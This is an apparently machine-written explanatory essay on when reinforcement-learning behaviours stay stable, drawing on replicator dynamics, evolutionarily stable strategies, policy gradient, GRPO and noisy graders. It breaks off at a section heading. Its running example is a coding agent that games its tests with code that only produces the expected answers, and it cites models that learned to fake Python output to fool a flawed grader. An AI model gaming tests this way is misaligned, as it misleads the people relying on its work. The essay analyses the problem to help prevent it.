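# Stability of learned strategies under a fixed reward and under distribution shift

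## What it means for a learned behaviour to be stable

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that actions with good scores become more likely. After enough rounds, the agent relies on a few ways of behaving and has mostly stopped using the rest. People then use the agent, often for months and in circumstances its training never included, and want to know whether the behaviour they saw at the end of training will last. Biologists, game theorists and statisticians have each worked on part of that question, but they do not all mean the same thing by "stable", and it is easy to take one kind of stability as evidence of another.

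### Strategies and their shares

The score is the reward. The policy is the agent's whole rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, define both terms in much this way. A strategy, as the word is used here, is something smaller: one way of behaving that can gain or lose probability during learning. A policy can mix several strategies. (Game theorists often use "strategy" for the whole rule, which is worth remembering when reading them.)

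Take a coding agent, a language model that writes and repairs software. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's condition before reinforcement learning shapes what it goes on to learn, describes a toy version with three strategies. The agent can fail the task, for an average reward of 0. It can try to solve the task faithfully, which works on 80% of tasks and so earns 0.8 on average. Or it can exploit the tests that check its work, say by writing code that produces the expected answers and does nothing else, and this always earns the full 1.0. With $p$ for the probability of each strategy, the average reward of the policy is

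$$\bar{R} = 0 \cdot p_{\text{fail}} + 0.8\,p_{\text{faithful}} + 1.0\,p_{\text{exploit}}.$$

Suppose the agent starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which give an average reward of 0.42. Faithful solving gets a reward of 0.8, nearly twice the average, so its probability rises. Much later, the agent might solve faithfully 95% of the time and exploit the tests the other 5%. Faithful solving still gets 0.8, but the average has risen to 0.81, so further training moves probability towards the exploit. A strategy becomes more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the average. Geodesic ran this model from several starting points and found that, whenever the exploit was rare enough at the start, the agent first moved towards faithful solving and then towards the exploit if training continued. The group offers the model as a source of intuitions and says explicitly that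 it proves nothing about real language models.

The same arithmetic applies to a large animal population, with shares of the population in place of the agent's probabilities and offspring in place of reward. Whatever does better than average again spreads. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, treats a strategy's share of a population and an action's probability in a policy as the same number. A population whose shares have stopped changing corresponds to a training run that has converged. For some learning rules, as the learning steps become very small, the agent's probabilities follow the same equation that biologists use to describe how shares grow, the replicator equation.

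The comparison has limits. In many population models, individuals copy neighbours who are doing better, whereas a reinforcement learning agent revises its behaviour from its own results. Zheng and colleagues describe this as the difference between looking outward and learning from consequences. The payoffs also differ, because an animal's gain from fighting hard depends on how its opponents fight, while the coding agent's payoffs of 0.8 and 1.0 do not depend on how often it uses either strategy.

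### Three questions in one word

A learned behaviour can be called stable because it persists while the same training continues, because no rival strategy can displace it, or because it persists when the environment changes. A behaviour can be stable in any one of these senses but not in another.

Stability under continued training is the easiest kind to observe, because one only has to keep the run going. It corresponds to the technical notion of a stable rest point, a state where learning stops. If a small disturbance, such as an unlucky batch of attempts, moves the learner away from this state, the learner returns to it.

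*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) is the classic statement of the question about rivals in biology. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to explain why animals of the same species so seldom fight to kill. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs. The usual explanation was that restraint is good for the species, but they thought this insufficient because restraint had to benefit the individual. They looked for what they called an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which is roughly a strategy that no rare mutant can beat once most of the population has adopted it.

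They tested the idea by simulating 2,000 contests for every pairing of five fighting strategies, with 60 points for winning, a loss of 100 for a serious injury, and smaller adjustments for scratches and for time saved. Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and retreats at once from an opponent who does. Hawk always uses them. In a population made up only of Mouse, everyone averages 29.0 points, and the population could stay as it is indefinitely if no other strategy appeared. But a single Hawk would average 80.0, so Mouse lasts only until a Hawk appears.

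This gap matters little for a trained agent if training keeps trying every strategy, because a beatable behaviour will visibly become less common. It matters more when training hardly ever tries a rival strategy. An exploit with a probability of one in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing in ten thousand attempts, and training can't reinforce it until it appears, so faithful solving would look completely stable in such a run.

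*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports experiments on games in which a familiar action usually works but a good player notices when to switch to another. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the models' original training text, 9 of 10 runs that compared attempts in small groups learned to switch, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the models' existing habit and left them worse off than before. The habit's survival mostly reflects how rarely the better alternative came up, so it is poor evidence about the habit itself.

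Stability in a changed environment is a separate matter, and the clearest demonstration of this is artificial. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two personas, about equally often. Each question came with a label, A or B. The persona called Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on questions with label A alone, rewarding correct answers. Alice took over almost completely. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B, although the questions were identical. More training under label A would only have reinforced Alice, so Bob could not have recovered. The researchers built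 this failure in deliberately and do not claim that natural failures look like it, but their experiment shows that a model can succeed in training and fail elsewhere even when it has the ability to succeed in both.

An older case comes from Maynard Smith and Price's simulation of five strategies. One of them, Retaliator, fights by convention until its opponent turns dangerous and then hits back. Maynard Smith and Price count it as an ESS because no other strategy does better in a population of Retaliators, though Mouse does equally well. Each dangerous blow in the simulation had a 0.10 chance of causing serious injury. They observe that raising this chance to 0.90 would give the advantage to whoever strikes first and make Hawk an ESS. By rough arithmetic, Retaliator would then no longer be one. A Hawk would win about nine contests in ten with its first blow, and even if it were seriously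 injured in all the rest, it would average about 44 points, against the 29.0 that Retaliators earn from one another.

In that example, winning still added 60 points and a serious injury still subtracted 100. A fixed reward is a fixed scoring rule, and what a strategy earns under that rule also depends on the environment. The coding agent's 1.0 for exploiting the tests depends on both the scoring rule and the training environment. If the test files were locked and the expected answers hidden, the exploit might earn nothing. Faithful solving would probably cope with that change quite well, but it loses to the exploit if the original training continues.

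### Ways an environment can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets afterwards. The idea comes from statistical learning, where the concern was a model fitted to one body of data and applied to another. Agents add further complications. Four kinds of shift matter most here.

In the simplest kind of shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while the relation between input and correct answer, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a notion that *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces to Shimodaira in 2000. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. Alice's trouble with label B was also covariate shift, since the label didn't affect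 the correct answer. In a related kind of shift, called prior-probability shift, the classes become more or less common while the members of each class look as they did before. The two can be impossible to tell apart from data alone, at least under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, so deciding which one has occurred takes some knowledge of how the change came about.

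When the dynamics change, the same action in the same state has different probable outcomes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as a change in $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Raising the chance of injury in the animal contests was a shift in dynamics. The taxonomy separately lists changes in how a state appears to the agent, such as a noisier sensor, and changes in how the policy itself runs. For example, running a model at lower numerical precision can alter its action probabilities even if the environment stays the same.

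The link between a cue and the goal can also change. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. An agent that heads for red things and an agent that heads for crosses earn the same reward there. In a maze with a red ring and a black cross, the first goes to the ring and the second to the cross. If an agent competently pursues the wrong object, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The nearest statistical category is concept shift, in which the same input now calls for a different answer. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) includes it in a standard list alongside the shifts in inputs and classes.

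Finally, other agents may adapt. A learner can treat the people and programs around it as part of the environment while their behaviour stays fixed. Garrido-Merchán points out that this fails once they are learning too. The shift can then be a response to the learner's own behaviour, so a strategy can do worse because it has become common.

For the coding agent the four kinds of shift would threaten different strategies. The cases below are only illustrations.

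| Kind of shift | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Tasks arrive in an unfamiliar programming language | Faithful solving works on fewer than 80% of tasks; the exploit may be untouched |
| New dynamics | The system discards any edit to a test file | An exploit that relies on such edits stops working |
| Changed link between cue and goal | The tests no longer cover what users need | Passing the tests ceases to be a sign of working code, even for an agent that never cheats |
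| Other agents who adapt | Reviewers learn to recognise code written only to satisfy tests | The exploit earns less the more often the agent uses it |

Real deployments will often combine several of these.

### The order of the checks

To judge whether a learned behaviour will last, we can start with what the training process selects for, which depends on the learning rule as well as the reward. We then compare the behaviour with rival strategies, including those that training seldom tries. If several behaviours could be stable, we ask which one a given run will reach from its starting point, and then whether the run has settled there or only slowed down. The reward may also leave something undecided, because policies with equal training scores can behave differently elsewhere. We therefore measure how much worse the behaviour performs in a changed environment, ask whether deployment is itself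 changing the environment, and check whether the behaviour survives further training for another purpose. We choose a training method to make a good behaviour stable only after these checks, because the remedy depends on which one the behaviour fails.

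## Work out what the training process selects for

A behaviour lasts under continued training only if the training keeps favouring it. To work out which behaviour training favours, we need each strategy's payoff and the rule that turns payoffs into changes in probability. In the simplest case, called constant selection, a strategy's payoff doesn't depend on how common any of the strategies are. The coding agent's three strategies are an example, with payoffs of 0, 0.8 and 1.0.

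### Selection with fixed payoffs

Write $p_i$ for the share of strategy $i$, $r_i$ for its payoff and $\bar{R}$ for the average payoff. The replicator equation is

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar{R}).$$

Comparing two strategies solves it. The average drops out of their ratio, and $\ln(p_i/p_j)$ changes at the constant rate $r_i - r_j$. Every ratio therefore grows or shrinks exponentially, which gives

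$$p_i(t) = \frac{p_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{r_j t}}.$$

A strategy's share at time $t$ is its starting share multiplied by $e^{\text{payoff} \times t}$, rescaled so that all the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the coding agent initially fails 90% of the time, solves the task faithfully 9% of the time and exploits the tests 1% of the time. At time 5 the three products are 0.90, $0.09e^{4} \approx 4.91$ and $0.01e^{5} \approx 1.48$, so faithful solving has about two thirds of the total.

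| Time | Failing | Faithful solving | Exploiting | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 12% | 67% | 20% | 0.74 |
| 11 | under 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 14% | 86% | 0.97 |

The exploit starts nine times rarer than faithful solving and gains on it at a rate of 0.2, so the two are equally common at time $\ln 9 / 0.2$, or about 11. Faithful solving peaks earlier, at 69% around time 5.9, when the average reward passes 0.8. It then loses share, but the average reward keeps rising because, under constant selection, it rises at a rate equal to the variance of the payoffs across strategies, which can't be negative. Someone watching only the reward curve would see steady improvement throughout and miss the decline in faithful solving.

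Any state in which one strategy has the entire share is a rest point of this equation. The only stable one is the state in which that strategy earns the highest reward, because in any other, a small share of a higher-reward strategy will grow.

Real learners update in steps. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) gives a common step-by-step version that multiplies each share by the exponential of its payoff and then rescales. With constant payoffs, this matches the formula above exactly at whole-number times. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning in games, identifies this version with multiplicative weights, an older algorithm.

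Cross-learning, a cruder rule, also follows the replicator equation on average. An agent that takes an action and receives a payoff $u$ between 0 and 1 moves that action's probability a fraction $\alpha u$ of the way towards 1, and shrinks the others in proportion. Averaged over the actions the agent might take, the change in $p_i$ is $\alpha p_i (r_i - \bar{R})$, which is the replicator equation times the step size. Garrido-Merchán cites Börgers and Sarin's 1997 theorem that, as the steps shrink, this random process converges to the replicator solution over any fixed, finite stretch of time, though the theorem does not cover the very long run.

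### What policy gradient does differently

Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that scored above average. The textbook version gives each strategy an adjustable number $\theta_i$, its logit, and turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

Training then moves each logit in the direction that increases the average reward $\bar{R} = \sum_j p_j r_j$. Raising $\theta_i$ increases $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_j$ at the rate $p_i p_j$. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

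$$\frac{\partial \bar{R}}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i r_i - p_i \sum_j p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - \bar{R}).$$

This looks like the replicator equation, but it describes the logit rather than the probability. In replicator dynamics, the logit would move at $r_i - \bar{R}$, with no $p_i$ in front. Under policy gradient, a rare strategy's probability changes slowly both because the agent seldom tries the strategy, so its logit moves slowly, and because a given change in the logit changes a small probability only slightly.

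For the coding agent, the average reward is 0.082 at the start, so the logit for faithful solving rises at a rate of $0.09 \times 0.718 \approx 0.065$ and the logit for exploiting rises at $0.01 \times 0.918 \approx 0.009$. The exploit therefore falls further behind faithful solving at first, even though it earns a higher reward. Under the replicator equation, it would gain on faithful solving from the start.

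Later, when the agent has almost stopped failing, the logarithm of the ratio between exploiting and faithful solving grows at $0.4\,p_{\text{exploit}}\,p_{\text{faithful}}$ under policy gradient, compared with a constant 0.2 under the replicator equation. With a learning rate of 1, an exploit that starts with a 1% share takes about 23 units of time to reach one half under the replicator equation and about 270 under policy gradient. If it starts at 0.1%, the times are about 35 and 2,500. Making the exploit ten times rarer therefore adds a fixed delay under the replicator equation but multiplies the time by about nine under policy gradient, so starting with a rare exploit delays its takeover much longer under policy gradient.

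Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if softmax weights over fixed strategies follow the exact gradient, and the strategies don't all earn the same reward, then every strategy that earns less than the maximum eventually loses all its probability. Among strategies that tie for the maximum, whichever starts ahead extends its lead. The model is simple, but within it, faithful solving is temporary if it earns less than the maximum, however long it lasts.

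The handicap also depends on the optimiser. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, which removes the extra $p_i$. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* shows that this natural gradient step is equivalent to the replicator step when every action has its own logit. *OpenSpiel* lists the absence of the extra $p_i$ weighting as a practical benefit, and it is one when we want the policy to learn the rare strategy.

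### Comparing answers in groups

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method that many developers use on tasks with checkable answers. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a grader marks each one 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each mark, divides by the group's standard deviation, and reinforces each answer according to the result.

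Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the average motion this produces. Let $p$ now be the probability of a wrong answer to a given prompt and $\eta$ the learning rate. With a perfect grader and one kind of right and one kind of wrong answer,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}.$$

Policy gradient alone would change $p$, the fraction of wrong answers, at a rate proportional to $[p(1-p)]^2$. Dividing by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, reduces the exponent from 2 to 3/2. The rest points are $p=0$ and $p=1$. From anywhere in between, $p$ falls to 0, so only the all-correct state is stable. Learning is fastest when the model gets half its answers right. Towards the end, $p$ shrinks like $4/(\eta t)^2$, far slower than the exponential decay under the replicator equation, so the last few errors take a long time to disappear.

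### When the grader makes mistakes

Most graders make mistakes. Suppose a grader accepts correct answers at some true-positive rate and wrong answers at some false-positive rate, and suppose its errors are random. Those two rates are then simply the average payoffs of correct and wrong answers. Their difference is

$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate},$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. Rad and colleagues show that the flow becomes

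$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,[p(1-p)]^2,$$

where $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the marks. Everything else on the right is positive, so the sign of $J$ fixes the direction. Above 0 the wrong answers die out. Below 0 they take over, and more training makes the model worse. At exactly 0 the average motion vanishes and only random drift remains.

A grader that accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has $J = 0.5$. When half the model's answers are wrong, the formula gives about half the training speed of a perfect grader, and Rad and colleagues say that such a run needs roughly twice as many steps. That estimate is fair only when about half the answers are wrong. When 1% are wrong, the noisy run moves at about a ninth of the speed of a run with a perfect grader. A perfect grader's marks hardly vary by then, and dividing by their small standard deviation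 magnifies the few corrections that remain. The noisy grader's marks still vary a lot, so the same division magnifies its corrections far less.

If a grader accepts 50% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, then $J = -0.1$ and wrong answers have the higher payoff. When half the answers are wrong, $p$ rises about a tenth as fast as a perfect grader would lower it.

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, which they trained to write Python programs for 10,239 problems. They judged correctness with unit tests, which run a program and compare its output with the expected one, and reversed the tests' verdicts at random at chosen rates. Each update compared eight attempts at a problem. Training lasted 1,410 updates, or two passes through the problems, and they ran every setting five times. They then measured the share of 594 held-out problems that the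 model solved on the first attempt, which was about 12.8% before training.

| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change is what the theory predicts in every row. The theory can also account for the gap between the two rows at $J = 0.3$. If about 87% of answers are wrong, as at the start, a grader that accepts no wrong programs gives marks that vary less, and by rough arithmetic the model should learn more than twice as fast. (Close to perfect accuracy the order would reverse.)

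The size of the collapse at $J = -0.1$ is harder to explain. By the same arithmetic, the speed there should be about a fifteenth of the speed of clean training, yet accuracy fell by more than clean training raised it. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers, which hit the length limit and scored zero. That would have made the true $J$ lower than intended.

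Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as $J$ is positive, noise delays the outcome without changing it. This is a result about the flow. In the experiment, the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and they take no position on what longer runs would do.

Other language-model experiments give the rule mixed support. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty graders. In one, researchers reversed the marks on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems. With correct marks, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though $J$ is 0.4 in that case and the theory predicts only slower learning. A positive $J$ is therefore a reason to expect improvement but doesn't guarantee it.

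### Errors that the model can trigger

The $J$ rule assumes random errors, and the coding agent shows how it can fail when errors aren't random. At the start, 7.2% of the agent's attempts are correct programs (80% of the faithful attempts), and the tests accept all of them. Of the 92.8% that are wrong, the tests accept only the exploits, which are 1% of all attempts. The tests therefore look almost perfect, with a false-positive rate of about 0.01 and a $J$ of about 0.99.

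In the first table, 54% of the agent's programs are correct at time 5 on the replicator path. By time 20, only 11% are correct and the false-positive rate has risen to 0.97. $J$ has fallen to about 0.03 by then, but it stayed positive the whole time correct programs were disappearing. $J$ averages over all wrong answers, while selection acts on each kind separately, so one highly rewarded kind of wrong answer is enough to displace correct programs, even if it is very rare at first.

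Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect in two small language models by training them on sums of decimal numbers and tampering with the grader. In one version, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write text that looked like Python code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the grader was intact. With some other similar errors, accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing.

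Wrongful rejections did much less harm. When the grader rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as usual. This makes sense, since the same correct answer in another format still earned full marks.

The damage from a trigger word depended on how often the model initially used it, multiplied by how much reward it added. These two factors are similar to probability and advantage in the policy gradient. The models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it added too little reward. A grader's overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the result. Listing the kinds of wrong answer the grader accepts, and estimating how often the model already produces each, is more useful.

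### How a KL penalty moves the rest point

Developers often add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty and $p_i^{\text{ref}}$ the reference probability of strategy $i$. For plain rewards with no standardising, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

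$$p_i = \frac{p_i^{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

This is the replicator solution with time replaced by $1/\beta$. If the coding agent's starting probabilities are the reference, a penalty of 0.2 holds it at the replicator equation's mixture for time 5, with 67% faithful solving and 20% exploiting. A penalty of 0.05 corresponds to time 20, when the exploit has an 86% share. The rest point is now in the interior, so several strategies keep a share indefinitely. But the mixture depends on the penalty as much as on the reward, and if later training drops the penalty, selection resumes from that mixture.

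Persistent exploration also keeps several strategies in use, but the final mix doesn't depend on the starting point. Garrido-Merchán describes a form of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action. A constant "temperature" adds a term to the replicator equation that acts like mutation, pushing all probabilities towards equality. With fixed payoffs, each strategy's share settles in proportion to $e^{r_i/\tau}$, where $r_i$ is its payoff and $\tau$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.2, the coding agent would exploit the tests 73% of the time, compared with 20% under a KL penalty of the same size. The rate is lower under the KL penalty only because the reference policy rarely exploited the tests.

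Standardising the marks, as GRPO does, complicates the picture. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses an idealised version in which every round finds the best policy under the penalty and then recomputes the standard deviation. With $s_n$ for the probability of a correct answer after round $n$, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, his recursion amounts to

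$$\frac{s_n}{1-s_n} = \frac{s_{\text{ref}}}{1-s_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{s_{n-1}(1-s_{n-1})}}\right).$$

The exponential is always greater than 1, so any fixed point has a higher success rate than the reference model. If the reference model succeeds 20% of the time, the recursion settles at about 68% for $\beta = 1$ and about 41% for $\beta = 2$. There can be more than one fixed point, and complete success is nearly always one of them.

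Mroueh also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with $\beta = 0.1$. Its average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. This agrees with the prediction that success should rise, but it is weak evidence for an interior rest point. At $\beta = 0.1$ the recursion multiplies the odds of success by at least $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, so the success rate on almost every question that the model could sometimes answer should have ended close to 100%. Mroueh found that success rates moved towards the predicted values during training but stopped short of them, which he attributes to computational and statistical error.

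With a faulty grader, the penalty limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward signal. Rad and colleagues show that the rest point is better than the reference policy if $J$ is positive, identical to it if $J$ is 0, and worse if $J$ is negative. Any penalty prevents complete collapse in their flow, though with a weak one the model can end up very close to collapse.

### What these models leave out

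Selection can only act on what the agent tries. In the flow of Rad and colleagues, a model with no chance of a correct answer stays at $p = 1$ forever, even though that rest point is unstable. Similarly, in Mroueh's experiment, the model barely improved on questions that it never answered correctly at the start.

A softmax never gives a strategy a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the barrier comes from sampling. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and GRPO compares eight attempts at a time, more than 99% of the groups contain no success. Every attempt in such a group gets the same reward, so the group contributes nothing to the update, as Gupta and Joshi note. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can shift weight among the lines of reasoning a model already has but can't reliably add new ones. A calculation of what training selects for can miss a rare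 exploit for the same reason.

The theorems also assume that each strategy has its own logit. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its strategies and prompts, so an update that reinforces one answer changes others as well. In the experiment with reversed marks on 40% of the questions, a model that learned every question separately would have learned to get those questions wrong. The actual model did almost as well as with correct marks, presumably because what it learned from the other 60% carried over. An exploit learned on one task could carry over to others in the same way.

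The theory predicts best when the strategies are nearly separate. In the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, the persona Alice took over from Bob, as their theorem predicts, and they found the same general pattern in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. But each answer began with the name of the persona that produced it. An ordinary model's answers have no such labels, so a developer has to decide which answers belong to one strategy before estimating its payoff. If the developer groups an exploit with honest failures, the group's average will hide the exploit's high payoff.

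## Test the behaviour against rival strategies

The coding agent's exploit earned 1.0 however often the agent used it. Many agents learn in settings where the scoring rule is fixed but a strategy's payoff depends on what the other players do. Biologists call the result frequency-dependent selection. For example, a program that learns a board game by playing copies of itself (self-play) meets harder opponents as it improves, so an opening that used to win can start to lose. Trading programs that bid against one another also face changing payoffs.

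We have to suppose that nearly everyone has adopted the behaviour and ask whether some rival strategy would then earn more reward. Ranking the strategies by reward is no longer enough, because the ranking can change as one of them becomes common.

### The ESS conditions

Write $E(S,T)$ for the average payoff to a player who uses strategy $S$ against an opponent who uses $T$. Suppose almost everyone uses $S$, a small fraction $\varepsilon$ uses $T$, and players meet at random. Their average payoffs are

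$$S:\ (1-\varepsilon)\,E(S,S)+\varepsilon\,E(S,T), \qquad T:\ (1-\varepsilon)\,E(T,S)+\varepsilon\,E(T,T).$$

When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the meetings with $S$ settle the matter unless they give both strategies the same payoff. In that case the rare meetings with $T$ break the tie. So $S$ is an ESS if every alternative $T$ falls short in one of two ways:

- $T$ does worse than $S$ when the opponent plays $S$, so that $E(T,S) < E(S,S)$; or
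- the two do equally well against $S$, but $T$ does worse than $S$ when the opponent plays $T$, so that $E(T,T) < E(S,T)$.

The definition covers only rare invaders and gives no measure of how large a group of them $S$ could keep out. In some of the experiments below, that size matters more than whether $S$ is an ESS.

The standard example is Hawk–Dove, a simpler version of Maynard Smith and Price's animal contests. Two animals compete for a prize worth 4. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury is worth $-6$. A Dove displays, and retreats if the other animal attacks. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or get hurt, so its average payoff is $(4-6)/2=-1$.

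| Payoff to | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

Neither pure strategy is an ESS, because a Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −1, and a Hawk among Doves earns 4 while the Doves earn 2. If a share $p$ of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk earns $4-5p$ and a Dove earns $2-2p$. These payoffs are equal at $p=2/3$.

Let $M$ be the strategy of playing Hawk two thirds of the time. Every strategy earns 2/3 against $M$, so every invader ties with it, and the tie-break determines whether $M$ is stable.

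- If the invader always plays Hawk, $M$ earns $-2/3$ against it, and it earns $-1$ against its own kind.
- If the invader always plays Dove, $M$ earns $10/3$ against it, and it earns 2 against its own kind.

$M$ does better in both comparisons. Against an invader that plays Hawk with any other probability $q$, its margin is $3(2/3-q)^2$, which is always positive, so $M$ is an ESS.

The average payoff in this population is $2-3p^2$. Selection lowers it all the way from 2 among Doves to 2/3 at the stable mix, whereas under constant selection the average reward never falls. So in self-play, a declining average score can mean that the learner is approaching its stable behaviour, not that training has gone wrong.

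### How ESS relates to other kinds of stability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. It is strict if any such change would lower that player's payoff. For a large population with a finite list of strategies, every strict equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy is an ESS, every ESS is a stable rest point of the replicator equation, and every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. The reverse implications all fail. The Hawk–Dove mix is an ESS but isn't strict, because every invader earns the same payoff against the mix as the mix earns against itself. Tit for Tat, discussed below, can be a Nash equilibrium that rival strategies can still enter by drift.

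A stable rest point that isn't an ESS is harder to picture. One occurs in this game:

| Payoff to | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 0 |

When each strategy has a third of the population, all three earn 2/3. Suppose A becomes slightly more common. That hurts B more than C, so B's share falls relative to C's. Because A does well against B and badly against C, this shift lowers A's payoff, and A's share falls back. Under the replicator equation, small disturbances from the equal split circle it and shrink in proportion to $e^{-t/3}$.

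Yet the even mix fails the ESS test. If every individual randomises equally over A, B and C, a mutant that always plays A earns 2/3 against them, the same as they earn against one another. But the even mix earns $-4/3$ against the mutant, while mutants earn 0 against one another, so the mutant spreads. The earlier correction no longer works, because C cannot displace B when each individual's mix is fixed. A policy that can adjust all three probabilities during self-play is in the earlier situation, where the correction is available. Passing the ESS test is therefore good evidence of stability for such a policy, but failing it doesn't prove instability.

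### When the players learn separately

So far there has been one population, or one policy playing itself. Suppose instead that two agents with separate policies play Hawk–Dove against each other, and that each follows the replicator equation. If the first plays Hawk with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)(2-3q), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=q(1-q)(2-3p).$$

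Both can stay at 2/3, but this equilibrium is unstable. If the first becomes slightly more aggressive, the second does better by playing Dove more often, which encourages the first to become more aggressive still. Eventually one always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove, even though the payoffs are the same as in self-play, where the mix was stable.

This happens quite generally. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, study learners that keep a running total of what each action would have earned. A learner chooses the probabilities that maximise its expected total minus a penalty, and the penalty discourages it from putting everything on one action. If the penalty is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, the learner follows the replicator equation. (The KL penalty of the previous section works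 differently. Here the totals keep growing while the penalty stays the same size, so the penalty gradually stops mattering.)

They prove that strict equilibria are stable for all such learners. This is because each player's action at a strict equilibrium earns more than any alternative, even if the other players change their strategies slightly. The gap between the actions' running totals keeps growing, so the player returns to the equilibrium action.

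At a mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player uses earn the same payoff. Those payoffs depend only on the other players, so a player that drifts from its equilibrium probabilities has no incentive to return to them. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) prove in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* that only strict equilibria can be stable and attracting for these learners.

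Their proof follows a whole cloud of starting points through the space of running totals. Since a player's payoffs don't respond to its own totals, the cloud can bend and stretch but its volume never changes. A fully mixed equilibrium that attracted its surroundings would have to shrink the cloud to a point. Pure strategies escape this restriction because the totals can move apart forever while the probabilities converge. With an entropy penalty, for example, a lead of 20 and a lead of 40 both give a probability very close to 1. (Mixtures of only some of the actions need a longer argument.)

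The theorem assumes continuous learning in which old payoffs never lose weight. If the learner gradually discounts them, volumes shrink and a mixed outcome can be stable.

In rock–paper–scissors, learners can cycle without ever settling. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the replicator equation keeps the product of the three actions' shares constant. A population that starts with 50% rock and 25% each of paper and scissors will later have 50% paper, then 50% scissors, then 50% rock again. It never reaches equal thirds, and a small disturbance only moves it to a different cycle. Two separate learners cycle in much the same way. Averaged over a long time, each action does get a third of the play, as Mertikopoulos and Sandholm's result on time averages implies, but a deployed policy is taken from a single moment in the cycle. Real learners also update in finite steps, and Flokas and colleagues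 cite work showing that this makes play in such zero-sum games drift away from the equilibrium.

### When strategies change gradually
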